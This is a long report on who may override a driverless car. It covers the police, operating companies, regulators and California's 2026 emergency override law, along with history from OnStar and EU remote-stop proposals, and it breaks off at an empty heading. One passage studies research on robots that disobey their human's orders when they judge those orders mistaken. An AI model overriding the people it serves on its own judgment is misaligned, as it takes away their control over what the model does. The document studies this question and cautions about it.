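# Who may override a driverless car: riders, police, companies, regulators and courts

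## What it means for a driverless car to obey, and to be overridden

A driverless car does all of its own steering, braking and lane-changing on public roads. The person inside is a rider, who names a destination but does none of the driving. Companies now run fleets of these cars as taxis ("robotaxis") in a number of cities. Usually the car goes where the rider asked. An override happens when the car carries out someone else's command, whatever the rider has ordered or wants. The command might come from a police officer, an employee of the company that runs the car, or a government agency, and the rules on who may give one differ a good deal from place to place.

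Suppose a police officer directing traffic at a junction raises a hand at an approaching driverless car. The rider, who is late, says "keep going", but the car stops behind the crosswalk. HughPickens.com describes nearly the same scene, without the rider's instruction, in *When Should Cops Be Allowed To Take Control of Self-Driving Cars?*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot summarising an article by Will Oremus. The post adds that human drivers have to pull over when an officer gestures for them to, and that it is reasonable to expect the same of self-driving cars. Most people would probably agree. One reader of Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* (2015) quoted the scene and wondered why it deserved special consideration.

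It deserves some because of what a human driver can do and the rider can't. A driver has a duty to stop for the officer, but also has a foot on the pedal. If she thinks the man in the road is an impostor, or if her passenger is bleeding badly, she can drive on and answer for it later, and a court may even decide that she was right. A car built to stop for raised hands takes that choice away. The software complies before the rider has any say, and a rider with an excellent excuse has no means of acting on it. The duty is the same as before, and the car now enforces it in advance. (Most people who drive on past a police officer do not have a bleeding passenger, of course, and a car that cannot flee has obvious attractions.)

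A driverless car obeys when it receives a command and changes its behaviour to match. By this definition, police can make a car stop without the car obeying them. Insurance Journal's *How to Get Autonomous Cars to Pull Over for Police* (2019) describes officers who came upon a Tesla driving itself down a highway with a driver who seemed incapacitated. They had no way to commandeer the software, so one patrol car held back the traffic behind while the officer following the Tesla pulled in front of it and slowed down until both cars had stopped. It appeared to be the first time that police had stopped a car on an open road under the control of an automated system. The officers never gave the Tesla a command. They relied on its programming to brake for whatever was in front, as it would have for any slow vehicle.

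### Which cars, and which "operator"

That Tesla was not a driverless car in this report's sense. Engineers classify automation on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which runs from 0 to 5. *Improved Perceptual Quality of Traffic Signs and Lights*, a paper on video for remote driving, describes the lower levels. At level 0 a human does everything. At level 1 the car can manage its speed or its steering, but not both. At level 2 it manages both while the driver stays ready to take the wheel, and the paper gives Tesla's Autopilot as an example. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the driver may read or send texts. A level 4 car needs no human ready to take over, but it drives itself only within limits set by its makers, such as certain streets or weather. A level 5 car would have no such limits. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*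 notes that the levels measure how much a driver is involved, not how sophisticated the technology is. The robotaxis at the center of disputes over overriding are level 4, so nobody aboard is supposed to drive, and an order to the car can't go through a driver.

The word "operator" causes more confusion than the levels do. In robot ethics it tends to mean the person who gives the robot its orders, such as the technician guiding a bomb-disposal machine. Research on driving at a distance uses the term "remote operator". In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of interfaces for this work, that person may either steer the car with wheel and pedals or guide it with commands. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) sorted the American state rules of the time. Some states required a driver in the control seat, ready to use a manual override. Others accepted a car with no human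 driver in it, and California required car makers to link their cars to remote operators, whom the makers could hire through another firm. In vehicle law the operator is often the company itself. "The operator stopped the car" could therefore mean that a rider, an employee at a screen or a corporation stopped it.

In this report, the operating company is the firm that runs the vehicles and is responsible for their driving. California law calls the permit holder the "manufacturer". A remote assistant is an employee who advises or instructs the car from a distance while the car still does the steering and braking. The assistant can tell the car to go round a parked van, but the car's software may still keep it from entering the gap. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes the car from a distance.

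### Two humans, two orders

The best-known rule about robots and orders comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Ohio State News' *Want responsible robotics?* reprints his three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless that would break the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that would break either of the other two.

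Under Asimov's Second Law, if neither order would hurt anyone, the car at the junction must obey both the rider's order to go and the officer's order to stop, because both are human beings. Asimov included an exception for harm but didn't rank the people who give the orders. The First Law would favor the officer if driving on might hit somebody in the junction. But on an empty road at night, where the officer wants to ask the rider about a burglary, stopping prevents no injury that the car could detect. If the officer's order should still take priority there, it must be for some other reason.

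According to a chapter in the 2015 German volume *Autonomes Fahren*, every autonomous vehicle known to its authors has an emergency switch, the "big red button", which returns control to the driver on demand. The driver can therefore overrule the machine. That fits poorly with Asimov's ordering, in which protecting human life outweighs any command, and the chapter also discusses when it is ethical for a car to hand control back at all. In the older cars, the person behind the wheel had final authority. A level 4 car has no driver to take back control, so nobody has that authority simply by sitting behind the wheel.

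In 2009, Robin Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State, proposed replacing the Second Law with "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles," in Ohio State News's wording. How far the robot must respond depends on its relationship to the person, so not everything a person says to it counts as an order from a superior. It might ignore a hacker completely, and it might politely tell someone who exceeds his authority that his superior should confirm the request. Even a senior person can be refused. Murphy and Woods mention aircraft whose protective software can bar the pilot from overriding it when there is no time for human reactions.

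This is much closer to what a driverless car needs. The officer and the rider have different roles, and only the officer's includes stopping traffic at a junction with a raised hand. But Murphy and Woods do not list the roles or say which takes priority on which subject. For cars, somebody has to decide that, whether a legislature, a regulator or, by default, a programmer at the operating company. The car must also recognise the role in practice. Murphy and Woods name this as a research problem, understandably, since anyone can buy a reflective vest and hold up a hand.

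It also helps to distinguish a person's knowledge from their right to command. Gharib, Lollini and colleagues (2020), in *Governance & Autonomy*, modelled who may limit whose freedom of action when several vehicles, drivers and roadside devices have to work together. They define authority as "the right to give orders, make decisions, and enforce obedience", and consider two kinds of power that might confer it. Expert power, which comes from knowing more, gives only the authority to monitor and warn. Legitimate power, which comes from a formal position that others are obliged to accept, also gives the authority to control.

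Their example is a driver overtaking on a two-lane road with an electronic assistant in the car. When she has a clear view ahead, the assistant has no authority over her. In fog or before a bend, she depends on roadside sensors, and the assistant may watch and warn. If she could not overtake safely even with that information, the rules give the assistant legitimate power to brake or block the lane change. This car has a driver, and the machine has power over the human, which is the reverse of the usual worry, but the distinction between knowing more and having legitimate power also applies to driverless cars. A remote assistant who sees on a camera that a street has flooded knows more than the rider does. Under this scheme, that is reason enough to tell the rider, but the assistant would need a rule allowing him to take the rider somewhere else.

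### When the machine's own judgement is the exception

Most research on disobedient robots concerns a different question, whether a machine should refuse an order that it estimates to be a mistake. The clearest treatment is *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In its example, a self-driving car should defer to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

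Their model has one human and one robot. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot carries out either that action or another. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or comfort for a car, and the weights, θ, represent what the human cares about. The human knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from her orders. She sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders a given action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and β measures how erratic she is. When β is near zero she almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large she orders almost at random.

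The robot's obedience is the probability that it does as ordered. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the average value of what it does minus the average value of what the human ordered. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. The main result is that a robot that acts on its average estimate of θ, given the orders so far, never does worse in expectation than the obedient one. The two do equally well only if the first robot also follows every order, which happens only if the human never errs. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot using a simpler estimate (maximum likelihood, the θ that best fits the orders so far) started out fairly obedient and grew less so as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

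All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the human, and Milli and colleagues don't think it will. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than a machine that simply follows orders. Irrelevant additions to the model make the robot more obedient. The maximum-likelihood robot is useful here because it follows her first order unless no set of preferences could make that order the best one. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots may in the long run decide intelligently when to obey, but that in the meantime designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

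Researchers are still working on this question. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for "empathic ethical disobedience" and cites the 2017 paper. The question also arises in remote driving. *Guiding, not Driving* recommends that a remote operator should be able to overrule a car that refuses to cross a shadow, but not send it into a deep puddle that lies outside the conditions it is designed for.

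This doesn't settle what the car at the junction should do, because the model includes no police officer. It has only one human, whose interests the robot shares, and disobeying her is a way to serve those interests better than following her orders would. An officer who stops the car isn't correcting the rider's mistake about what the rider wants. If a perfectly rational rider really does want, all things considered, to drive on, then by the theorem the best robot for him obeys every order he gives, and so it drives past the officer. Adding "stay out of trouble with the police" to the rider's preferences would produce the right behaviour for most riders, but the stop would then depend on the rider's wishes, and the car would drive on with exactly the riders whom the police most want to stop.

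A car might set aside a rider's order because its software estimates that the order is bad, or because someone else has the authority to overrule it. A more accurate estimate doesn't settle who has authority. The cases involving police, regulators and courts are about authority. The operating company's case involves some of both, since its staff and its software may each refuse a rider for the rider's own safety.

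### Five things someone else might order

Overrides also differ in what they take from the rider. Five commands, ordered roughly from mildest to most severe, cover most cases.

The simplest command is to stop. The rider loses time, and perhaps the trip, but can get out and walk away. A stop may be momentary, as at a junction, or it may immobilize the car, so that it stays stopped. Ordinary cars have had a similar feature for years. Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' blog post *Can Police control your self-driving car?* mentions that General Motors fitted 17,000 vehicles in 2009 with a "remote ignition block" for use after thefts.

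For people outside the car, telling it to move aside is nearly the opposite of telling it to stop. In Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Professor Barry Brown observed that driverless cars seem to stop dead by default when they meet a problem, and that this can cause chaos. A fire crew that finds a robotaxi blocking the entrance to a street needs it to move. On a wet road, or with another driver close behind, a hard stop may also be the most dangerous thing the car could do. Moving aside imposes slightly more on the rider than stopping does, because the car carries him to a spot that somebody else chose, even if it is only a few metres away.

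An order to keep out of an area removes streets and destinations from the map used by one car or a whole fleet. Many riders will never notice, but others will find that the car can't take them home. California's emergency override law, enacted in 2024, provides for such orders, and its requirements begin on 1 July 2026. Officials give the order by issuing an emergency geofencing message that names an area driverless cars must leave or avoid.

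Sending the car to another destination is a bigger step than the first three commands, because it takes the rider somewhere he didn't choose instead of delaying him or leaving him short of where he was going. The Conversation's *Driverless cars offer new forms of control*, a hostile opinion piece, warns that whoever controls the cars could reroute people to clear a road for a dignitary, send them to particular shops, or take them straight to a police station. A rider can't safely step out of a moving car, so redirecting it confines him for the length of the drive, even if the doors are unlocked.

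Locking the doors completes the confinement. Stare Into The Lights My Pretties relays a scenario from Hans Schönfeld, an innovation officer with the Dutch police. An owner reports a stolen car and agrees to a "takeover", the car drives itself to the nearest police station, and the thief stays locked inside until officers can arrest him. This second-hand account of an imagined case is not evidence that any force can do it, but it does show how easily commands to drive to a station and lock the doors combine. The owner's consent covers the car, but it is much less clear that it covers the person inside, who might be the thief's child or someone who borrowed the car from a cousin.

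The ranking is rough, because a stop in a live freeway lane at night is worse for a rider than a ten-minute detour, and an order to keep out of an area can strand someone who needs a hospital. Still, the power to give one of these commands should not be read as the power to give the others, even where the same software could carry out all five.

### Who might give the orders, and what to ask

Those who might override a driverless car include the officer in the road, whom the rider can see, and officials at a distance. California's term "emergency response official" covers police, first responders and dispatchers. The operating company can reach the car at any time through its remote staff and software. A regulator usually acts on the company rather than on the car, by changing the terms of a permit. A court may issue an order itself, or may have to decide afterwards whether a remote stop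 was a seizure, which in American constitutional law means that the state intentionally ended a person's freedom of movement. The Conversation adds city authorities to the list and supposes that all of them will want to use such powers, but this is only a critic's prediction.

People with no authority over a driverless car may also try to control it. The abstract of *Self-Driving Vehicles* (Hansson, Belin and Lundgren, 2021), an overview of the ethical issues such cars raise, says that terrorists and others can hack into a vehicle and make it crash. It also mentions that digital information about routes and destinations can be used to show passengers commercial or political messages. Such messages are not overrides, because they leave the rider's order in place. Hacking matters for lawful overrides too, because a criminal can try to use any channel through which an official can stop a car,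 and the rider may not be able to tell which of them stopped it.

Six questions distinguish one arrangement from another: who may give an order, what they may order, on what grounds, who or what carries it out, who is told, and who reviews it afterwards. The answers are simple when a police officer directing traffic at a junction signals a car to stop. She may give that order because she is directing traffic, and the car's software carries it out after the cameras detect her hand. The rider can see her through the windscreen and can take her badge number if he wants to complain.

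If the same officer stops the car by pressing a button at a desk twenty miles away, the rider no longer has most of those answers. He sees an empty road, has no badge number to take, and may not know whether the police, the company, a thief or a fault stopped the car.

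## Proposals to let the police stop a car remotely

Proposals to let the police stop cars remotely are older than robotaxis. In December 2003, British police wanted this power, according to Techdirt's *Police In UK Want To Stop Your Car* (2003). The post described the technology as fairly easy, since some anti-theft systems already let people turn off an engine remotely. Its greater concern was that drivers would get no warning before their cars stopped. Five months later, an MP asked the Home Office whether the government would make the driver of a stolen car legally responsible for an accident caused after someone had immobilised the car remotely. The minister replied that there were no such plans, and that stopping cars remotely was technically possible but doing it safely and securely was "some way off", according to Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament.

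### Stolen cars, with the owner's consent

General Motors had a working prototype within a few years. In October 2007 it demonstrated Stolen Vehicle Slowdown, a feature of OnStar, its subscription service that connects cars to human advisers. The press release, *GM and OnStar Create Technology to Help Save Lives* (2007), lists the steps. The owner reports the theft to the police and then calls OnStar, which checks that she hasn't opted out of the feature. OnStar finds the car by satellite and tells the police where it is. Once officers have the car in clear view, they may ask for a slowdown. An OnStar adviser then sends a signal that cuts engine power, and the car gradually slows. According to *Where Do You Think You’re Going, Car Thieves?*, a page from OnStar's Arabian service, the adviser must first confirm that the police can see the car and must go over its location and details again.

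Under this arrangement, the police cannot stop the car remotely by themselves. The owner must have reported a theft and not opted out, and a company employee must be willing to send the signal. The person at the wheel, presumably the thief, has no say.

OnStar first used the slowdown in a carjacking in October 2009, in Visalia, California. According to a General Motors press release, a man with a shotgun took a Chevrolet Tahoe from Jose Ruiz and his cousin at about 3:15 a.m. Ruiz flagged down a police officer and asked the police to use OnStar. OnStar's advisers located the Tahoe and blocked its ignition, so that the robber couldn't restart it if he stopped before the officers found him. When the officers had the car in sight, they asked for the slowdown. The engine dropped to idle speed while the brakes and power steering kept working, and the robber got out and ran a short distance. Ruiz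 had his car back within 16 minutes of the first contact with OnStar.

The company chose to publicise this success, but OnStar seems to have used the power sparingly. It used the feature on 38 cars in the first year, including some parked cars, where the police wanted to prevent a chase. *OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns* (2013) puts the total after five years at nearly 250, or about four a month. In 2009 the service was taking roughly 500 calls a month about stolen vehicles, so perhaps one reported theft in a hundred ended in a slowdown. The figures come from General Motors and count slowdowns only. They don't show how many chases the feature prevented, or whether a signal ever reached the wrong car.

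General Motors still offers the feature. *Stay ahead of vehicle theft this summer with simple steps and OnStar* (2026) puts requests at 1,500 a month in North America and lists the same conditions as before: the owner reports the theft, the police confirm it, and OnStar slows the car only when the police judge that it is safe. OnStar gives the car's location only to the police, not to the owner, according to General Motors' *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*. The company also sells businesses with many vehicles a tool called Drive Block, which lets a fleet manager disable a vehicle from a web platform to block unauthorized use. The company's description doesn't mention having to call the police first. The fleet manager's position is closer to that of a robotaxi company, which owns the car but isn't in it.

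### Every car, whether the owner agrees or not

Police in Europe planned to go further. On 23 January 2014, in *EU* (2014), Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, made public a six-year plan by the European Network of Law Enforcement Technology Services (ENLETS), through which EU police forces share technology. The plan, the Council of the European Union's *ENLETS Work programme 2014-2020* (2013), has one short paragraph on "Remote Stopping Vehicles". According to that paragraph, offenders take risks to escape, and the police mostly can't chase them because they have no safe and efficient way to stop the vehicle. The project would therefore look for a technical solution that could become a "build in standard" for all cars entering the European market.

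Owners could not opt out if the feature were standard in every car. The paragraph also does not specify who could send the signal, for which offences, or whether the owner would be told. Its only limit is a mention of tools for "a proportionate response". David Davis MP's *David Davis comments on EU’s secret plan* reports that Tony Bunyan, Statewatch's director, asked first for evidence of a problem and then for guidelines on use. His request seems modest given how little the paragraph specified.

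The network, however, could not put a stopping device in cars. Members took part voluntarily, and those in its core group spent 10 to 20 per cent of their working time on it. The work on stopping vehicles was part of a two-year exchange of best practices among 21 countries, which also covered number-plate cameras and video surveillance. Business Standard's *EU considers remote 'car-stopping device' for increasing police efficiency* cites a BBC report that even a technical proposal would take several years to draft.

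*The Telegraph* nevertheless called it a secret EU plan, and members of the European Parliament wanted to know whether the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, was behind it. In *System for stopping cars remotely*, Van der Kammen (2014) asked eight questions, including whether the Commission was "directly or indirectly" involved in any such thinking. Two other members also asked about the plan, and one of them, Diane Dodds, named ENLETS. On 1 April 2014, the Commission gave all three the same one-sentence answer, saying that it was not aware of the plans and was not working on any such initiative. The EU's official journal published the exchange (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, *Anfragen zur schriftlichen Beantwortung mit Antwort*, 2014).

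The second half of that answer may well have been true, if "initiative" meant a draft law. The Commission's claim that it didn't know the network's plans is harder to believe, because it was paying for the network. The network's work programme mentions an EU grant for the project that included remote stopping. Statewatch's *EU funding for network developing surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping tools* later reported that the Commission's home affairs department had confirmed €500,000 for the network's work in 2015, which still included remote stopping.

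The EU did not require new cars to carry the device, though press reports had suggested that they might by the end of 2020. Some proposals involved devices that need no help from the car maker. According to Statewatch's *UK*, British police were interested in a microwave beam that shuts down a car's fuel pumps, as if the tank had run dry. An inspector thought that officers might fire it from a following car or mount it on road gantries linked to number-plate cameras. CORDIS's *Remotely disabling vehicles* describes SAVELEC, an EU-funded project that tested electromagnetic ways of stopping a car and examined the legal and ethical questions. Such a beam has to be fired from near the car, whereas police could have used a built-in receiver to stop a car from their headquarters.

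### From the engine to the software

All of these devices target the engine, because it is the only part of an ordinary car that an outsider can control without going through the driver. A driverless car is steered by software, which can follow more complicated instructions than "lose power".

The scene of the officer who halts a self-driving car with a raised hand comes from a 2015 report that RAND, an American research organisation, wrote for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. The officer signals the car, not the rider, who is looking at his phone and may not notice until the car has stopped. Techdirt quotes another passage in which an officer orders an empty car to move because it is parked illegally or is too near an emergency. The car recognises the officer and the order, moves, and automatically notifies its owner and occupants. Neither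 OnStar's procedure nor the ENLETS paragraph includes such a notification. The RAND report also describes an officer asking a car who is inside and where it has been, "with the appropriate judicial clearances". It warned that these capabilities could be abused if they were not tightly controlled, though Techdirt complained that it offered few solutions.

HughPickens.com reports that the journalist Will Oremus accepted that police should have some power over self-driving cars but questioned its limits. He asked whether an officer could also stop a car because he suspected someone in it of a crime, and whose order would take priority if that person wanted to keep going.

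Oremus's first question changes the reason for the stop. The officer in the junction is keeping people from being run over, and a car that stops for her is driving properly. An officer who stops a car because she suspects a passenger is investigating, and the law already sets conditions for that (American courts treat such a stop as a seizure). Those conditions don't obviously loosen because the car is driverless. The second question had an obvious answer when a driver controlled the pedals. One reader of the Slashdot post proposed giving the rider similar control through a red button that keeps the car going to its destination, a police station or a hospital unless something physically blocks it. He argued that the police could accept this because a car that obeys the traffic laws can't outrun them, so they could follow it to wherever it is going, or surround it and slow down.

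That answer is better than it may look, because it lets the rider refuse an impostor and only delays a real officer. It fails if letting the car continue is itself dangerous, for instance if the car is carrying a bomb.

RAND returned to the subject in April 2016 with *The Police Could Be Controlling Your Self-Driving Car*, a commentary by Martin Libicki, one of its senior management scientists. The commentary begins with uses that few people would object to, such as clearing a lane for an ambulance or steering cars around a fire, then moves to chases, drunk people who insist on driving themselves, and terrorists. Libicki then works out what an override would require. Every car would need a channel for real-time commands and software that lets those commands override its own logic, and every make would have to interpret a command in the same way. The system would have to verify who sent a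 command and be able to address one car instead of all the cars in the neighborhood. Owners would have to be unable to "jail-break" their cars, meaning to alter the software so that it ignores commands, and few or no human-driven cars could remain.

Libicki points out that if every American police officer had a button to stop cars remotely, there would be hundreds of thousands of authorized users, and more if the power extended to the National Guard, fire crews and bus drivers. He offers this as an order of magnitude, not an estimate. OnStar works very differently, because a police officer who wants a car stopped has to persuade a company adviser who is looking at the theft report.

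At a US Department of Transportation meeting on self-driving vehicles in March 2018, law enforcement officials showed interest in being able to stop the vehicles in emergencies and to reroute them to a destination of the officials' choosing. The Truth About Cars' *Should Police Have the Ability to Track and Disable Self-driving Vehicles?*, which draws on a Reuters report, called the prospect of the government locking people in their own cars "genuinely terrifying". Participants at the meeting warned that terrorists could also use such access, and many thought a massive cyberattack on these vehicles was inevitable.

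### A sleeping driver, and what police asked for

A remote stop would have been useful to California police in November 2018, when officers boxed in a Tesla with an unresponsive driver. The car was doing 70 miles per hour on Route 101, and police lights and sirens didn't wake him. Tesla's system was supposed to slow the car to a stop if it detected no hands on the wheel, yet the car seems to have traveled about ten miles without human help, Insurance Journal reports. Police said the driver failed a sobriety test, and prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence.

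The officers had never used the technique or been trained in it, but they happened to know enough about Teslas to improvise. The case shows a need for a more reliable way to stop the car, though not clearly for a police switch. A car that recognised a siren and pulled over would have worked as well, as would a Tesla employee who could slow the car at the patrol's request. OnStar had been offering roughly that service for ten years.

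The priorities of a panel that met in July 2019 suggest the same conclusion. The National Institute of Justice sponsored the panel, and RAND and the Police Executive Research Forum, a police research organisation, ran it. The institute's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes the members as leaders from law enforcement, industry and traffic safety, along with researchers. The organisers gave them scenarios about traffic stops, collisions, emergencies such as evacuations, and side issues such as keeping cars out of closed zones. From these the panel identified 33 needs. The project team ranked the needs by combining the importance of each problem with the chance of solving it, so a serious problem that was unlikely to be solved could rank below a smaller one that a training course would fix.

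Seventeen needs reached the top tier, including a secure way to direct a car or communicate an officer's intentions to it, though the panel noted that electronic signalling could itself introduce a security risk. Many of the other needs were more basic, such as knowing whether a car was driving itself at all, checking its documents, and reaching a responsible human during a stop. The panel also wanted guidelines on how driverless cars behave when officers pull them over. The Institute's summary gives pulling off the road at a safe spot as an example of standard behaviour that police should be able to expect everywhere. Officers who can rely on a car to do this have much less need to stop it remotely.

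Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and can prevent or limit the car's operation. The section gives no police officer, agency or company a remote command. The car's own equipment would assess the driver and act on the result. Opponents nevertheless feared a "kill switch" that would let the government shut cars down. A false reading could strand a sober person, which is a reasonable objection to the technology, but it would not involve an override by somebody else. The regulator asked for public comment in January 2024 and missed the law's November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

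### How much a remote stop would add

The oldest argument for a remote stop is that it would end police chases. When General Motors announced its system in 2007, it cited federal figures of about 30,000 chases a year in the United States, causing roughly 300 deaths. The argument is serious for ordinary cars but weak for robotaxis, which keep to the speed limit and give riders no controls they could use to flee. Among self-driving cars, it applies mainly to those that still have a steering wheel, because a fugitive could take over the driving.

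The argument that police need a remote command to stop cars with incapacitated riders has also weakened since the Tesla stop. In 2018 Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, published instructions for police. According to the instructions, its cars are designed to pull over at the first safe place when they detect a police car behind them with its lights flashing. The rider doesn't have to do anything, so the car can stop even if he has passed out. The police can also telephone the company's staff. A remote police command would help only where no patrol car is close enough for its lights to be detected.

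Cars used as weapons are a harder case. Saul Jaeger, a police lieutenant in Mountain View, California, raised the possibility in Insurance Journal that someone could order a car, throw a backpack in it, send it off and then blow it up. A remote stop would be useful here, because nobody aboard would respond to a siren and an officer who boxed the car in would be next to the bomb. But the police would have to know which car to stop, and the bomb would still be dangerous wherever the car halted. An attacker who owned the car would also have good reason to disable its receiver first. He probably couldn't do that in a robotaxi, so the case for remote stops is stronger for company fleets than for private cars.

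Another argument is that driverless cars could deprive the police of traffic stops, since cars that break no traffic laws give officers no reason to stop them. Aristotle Wolfe, a commander in the California Highway Patrol, pointed out in a master's thesis, *Unstoppable?* (2017), that traffic stops are the most common way American police and citizens meet face to face, and that officers use them to detect other crimes. Wolfe worried about drug smuggling, human trafficking and vehicles used as weapons, and urged the police to find substitutes for the traffic stop.

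Critics of remote stops could quote the same passage. They object to pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor violation, such as a broken tail-light, as an excuse to look into something else. A driverless car takes away that excuse, but if police could stop it remotely whenever they liked, they would no longer need one. A supporter can reply that the law could require the same grounds for a remote stop as for any other. That would be enough in principle, but somebody would have to be able to check the grounds afterwards, and a stop made from a desk has fewer witnesses than one made at the roadside.

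A remote stop could also affect many cars at once. One Techdirt reader imagined the police halting every car in an area so that a fleeing suspect would have to go on foot. Police can already close roads, but a roadblock takes officers and everyone can see it. Libicki's requirement that a command reach one car and not its neighbors would help, but some harmless uses require reaching many cars at once. Insurance Journal describes a state trooper who, in theory, could use a handheld device at an expressway crash to tell all the driverless cars nearby to steer clear. The same channel could presumably carry an order to stop, and then only a rule about who may send which command would prevent the channel from being used that way.

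People already impersonate police officers to stop drivers. A Slashdot reader told of a woman driving on the interstate at night when an unmarked car with a red light came up behind her. She phoned the police to say that she would drive on to the nearest gas station, and the man turned out to be a fake officer. A car that pulled over automatically would have stopped for him, so the objection about impostors also applies to cars that stop for flashing lights. Electronic commands might be safer if the car can verify the sender. But verification wouldn't stop a real officer from misusing the power or a thief from using a stolen device, and Libicki's hundreds of thousands of users would include some of both.

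An opinion column in The Washington Times (2014) predicted that hackers would race to break the European device, and added that police might stop the wrong car. Robotaxis already have a remote connection that hackers could attack, because they receive instructions from company staff, but every additional organisation with access makes a break-in more likely. Diane Dodds also raised privacy with the Commission. Stopping a particular car remotely requires knowing where it is.

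Together, these arguments favor leaving the switch with the company and letting the police ask it to stop a car. Asking by telephone takes a minute or two, a delay that matters if the car is carrying a bomb but hardly matters if the passenger is drunk.

Limited evidence suggests that the public also cares about who can stop a car remotely. In April 2014 Recombu reported a British survey by the insurance comparison site Comparethemarket.com about the ENLETS plan. Forty-seven per cent of respondents thought it would "lead to a Big Brother state", 46 per cent worried that police could abuse the power, and 29 per cent believed that the device could cause more accidents than it prevented. Yet 48 per cent would have backed it if they could activate it themselves, for instance after a theft. Recombu did not give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, and the survey was about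 ordinary cars. General Motors claimed in 2007 that 95 per cent of OnStar subscribers wanted its slowdown feature, but these people already paid for the service and could opt out.

Both results concern owners, who could imagine using the switch against a thief. A robotaxi's rider doesn't own the car, so if the company consents to a stop as the owner, it is agreeing to stop a car with somebody else inside.

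## California's emergency override law of 2026

Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer calls from police officers, firefighters and dispatchers within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to stop or move the car. Officials may also order a company to keep all its cars out of an area. These rules are in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which the legislature added in 2024 through Assembly Bill 1777. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the companies' permits, adopted detailed regulations in April 2026.

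### A grass fire and a blackout

San Francisco's fire department has complained repeatedly about driverless cars entering emergency zones and affecting its work, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. A firefighter can usually get a human driver to back out of such a zone by shouting, but a robotaxi may be empty, and a rider in the back seat can't move it.

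In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near an active grass fire outside Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and nobody could redirect it. A California Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. This account comes from a press release by Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Assembly Bill 1777 had passed by then, but its requirements would not take effect for almost another year.

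They were still not in force in December 2025, when a power cut hit San Francisco and Waymo's cars stalled and blocked intersections. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, puts the number of stalls at more than 1,500. Dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes for the company's help, and more than 60 of the cars had to be moved, in two cases by first responders. Cortese's office gives about 1,500 as the number of vehicles, but one car can stall several times, so the number of cars may well have been lower. Both accounts come from supporters of a stricter law (Conklin lobbies for California's cities), and both qualify the number with "reportedly".

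The blackout is good evidence that officials needed to reach the companies faster, but weaker evidence that they needed more power to give orders, because no official had told these cars to stop and the company presumably wanted them moving too. On paper, Section 38751 would have cut the wait for an answer from 53 minutes to 30 seconds. But it sets no deadline for clearing the road, and an employee who answers immediately may have hundreds of other stalled cars to deal with.

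### What happens when an official calls

The section applies to companies whose cars run without a human operator aboard. According to the text on FindLaw, each company must keep a telephone line for emergency response officials, free to public agencies, whenever one of its cars is on a public road. A remote employee must answer within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness" of all the company's cars. Every car must also have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote employee within 30 seconds. A dispatcher will normally use the telephone, but the voice device is more useful to a firefighter beside the car, who may not have the company's number.

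The employee must be able to immobilize the car, allow the official to move it, or cause it to move as the official directs. A May 2024 version of the bill required an ability to "move" the car as directed, and the final version changed this to "cause the autonomous vehicle to move". The new wording better fits a remote assistant, who can choose a way out and leave the steering to the car.

The list of abilities also ends in "or", so a company could argue that it needs only one of them. That matters for cars with no steering wheel, which a firefighter can't drive away. The California DMV had proposed stricter wording in its draft regulations. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes made after public comment, commenters said that the draft went beyond the statute. They also doubted that makers of purpose-built driverless vehicles could let an official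 move the car. The DMV revised its wording to match the statute and specified that the passage on override systems applies only to cars that have one.

Section 38751 requires the employee to be able to do these things, but it doesn't explicitly require him to do them whenever an official asks. A company that depends on the DMV for its permit will rarely refuse a fire captain. Still, the wording leaves the employee some room to ask why, as an OnStar adviser would, or to object that the captain's chosen street is flooded.

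The section doesn't expressly limit these calls to emergencies either. A detective is a peace officer and therefore an emergency response official, so she could call the line and ask the company to immobilize a car just to question a passenger about last week's burglary. A court might well decide, though, that a section about emergencies covers only emergencies. Constitutional law would determine whether such a stop was also a seizure.

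The regulations include rules about the employee who takes the call. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets a remote assistant give the car "revised goals and/or tasks", which would presumably include a new destination. The DMV had planned to require individual permits for remote assistants, as it still does for remote drivers, but it dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that assistants don't drive. It added that high turnover among these employees would make permits a burden for companies. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff rules to cars in commercial service.

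Federal law may displace the requirement for a voice device, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, because the requirement could intrude on vehicle design, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates. The telephone line is probably less open to this objection because it is a service the company provides, not part of the car.

### Taking the wheel

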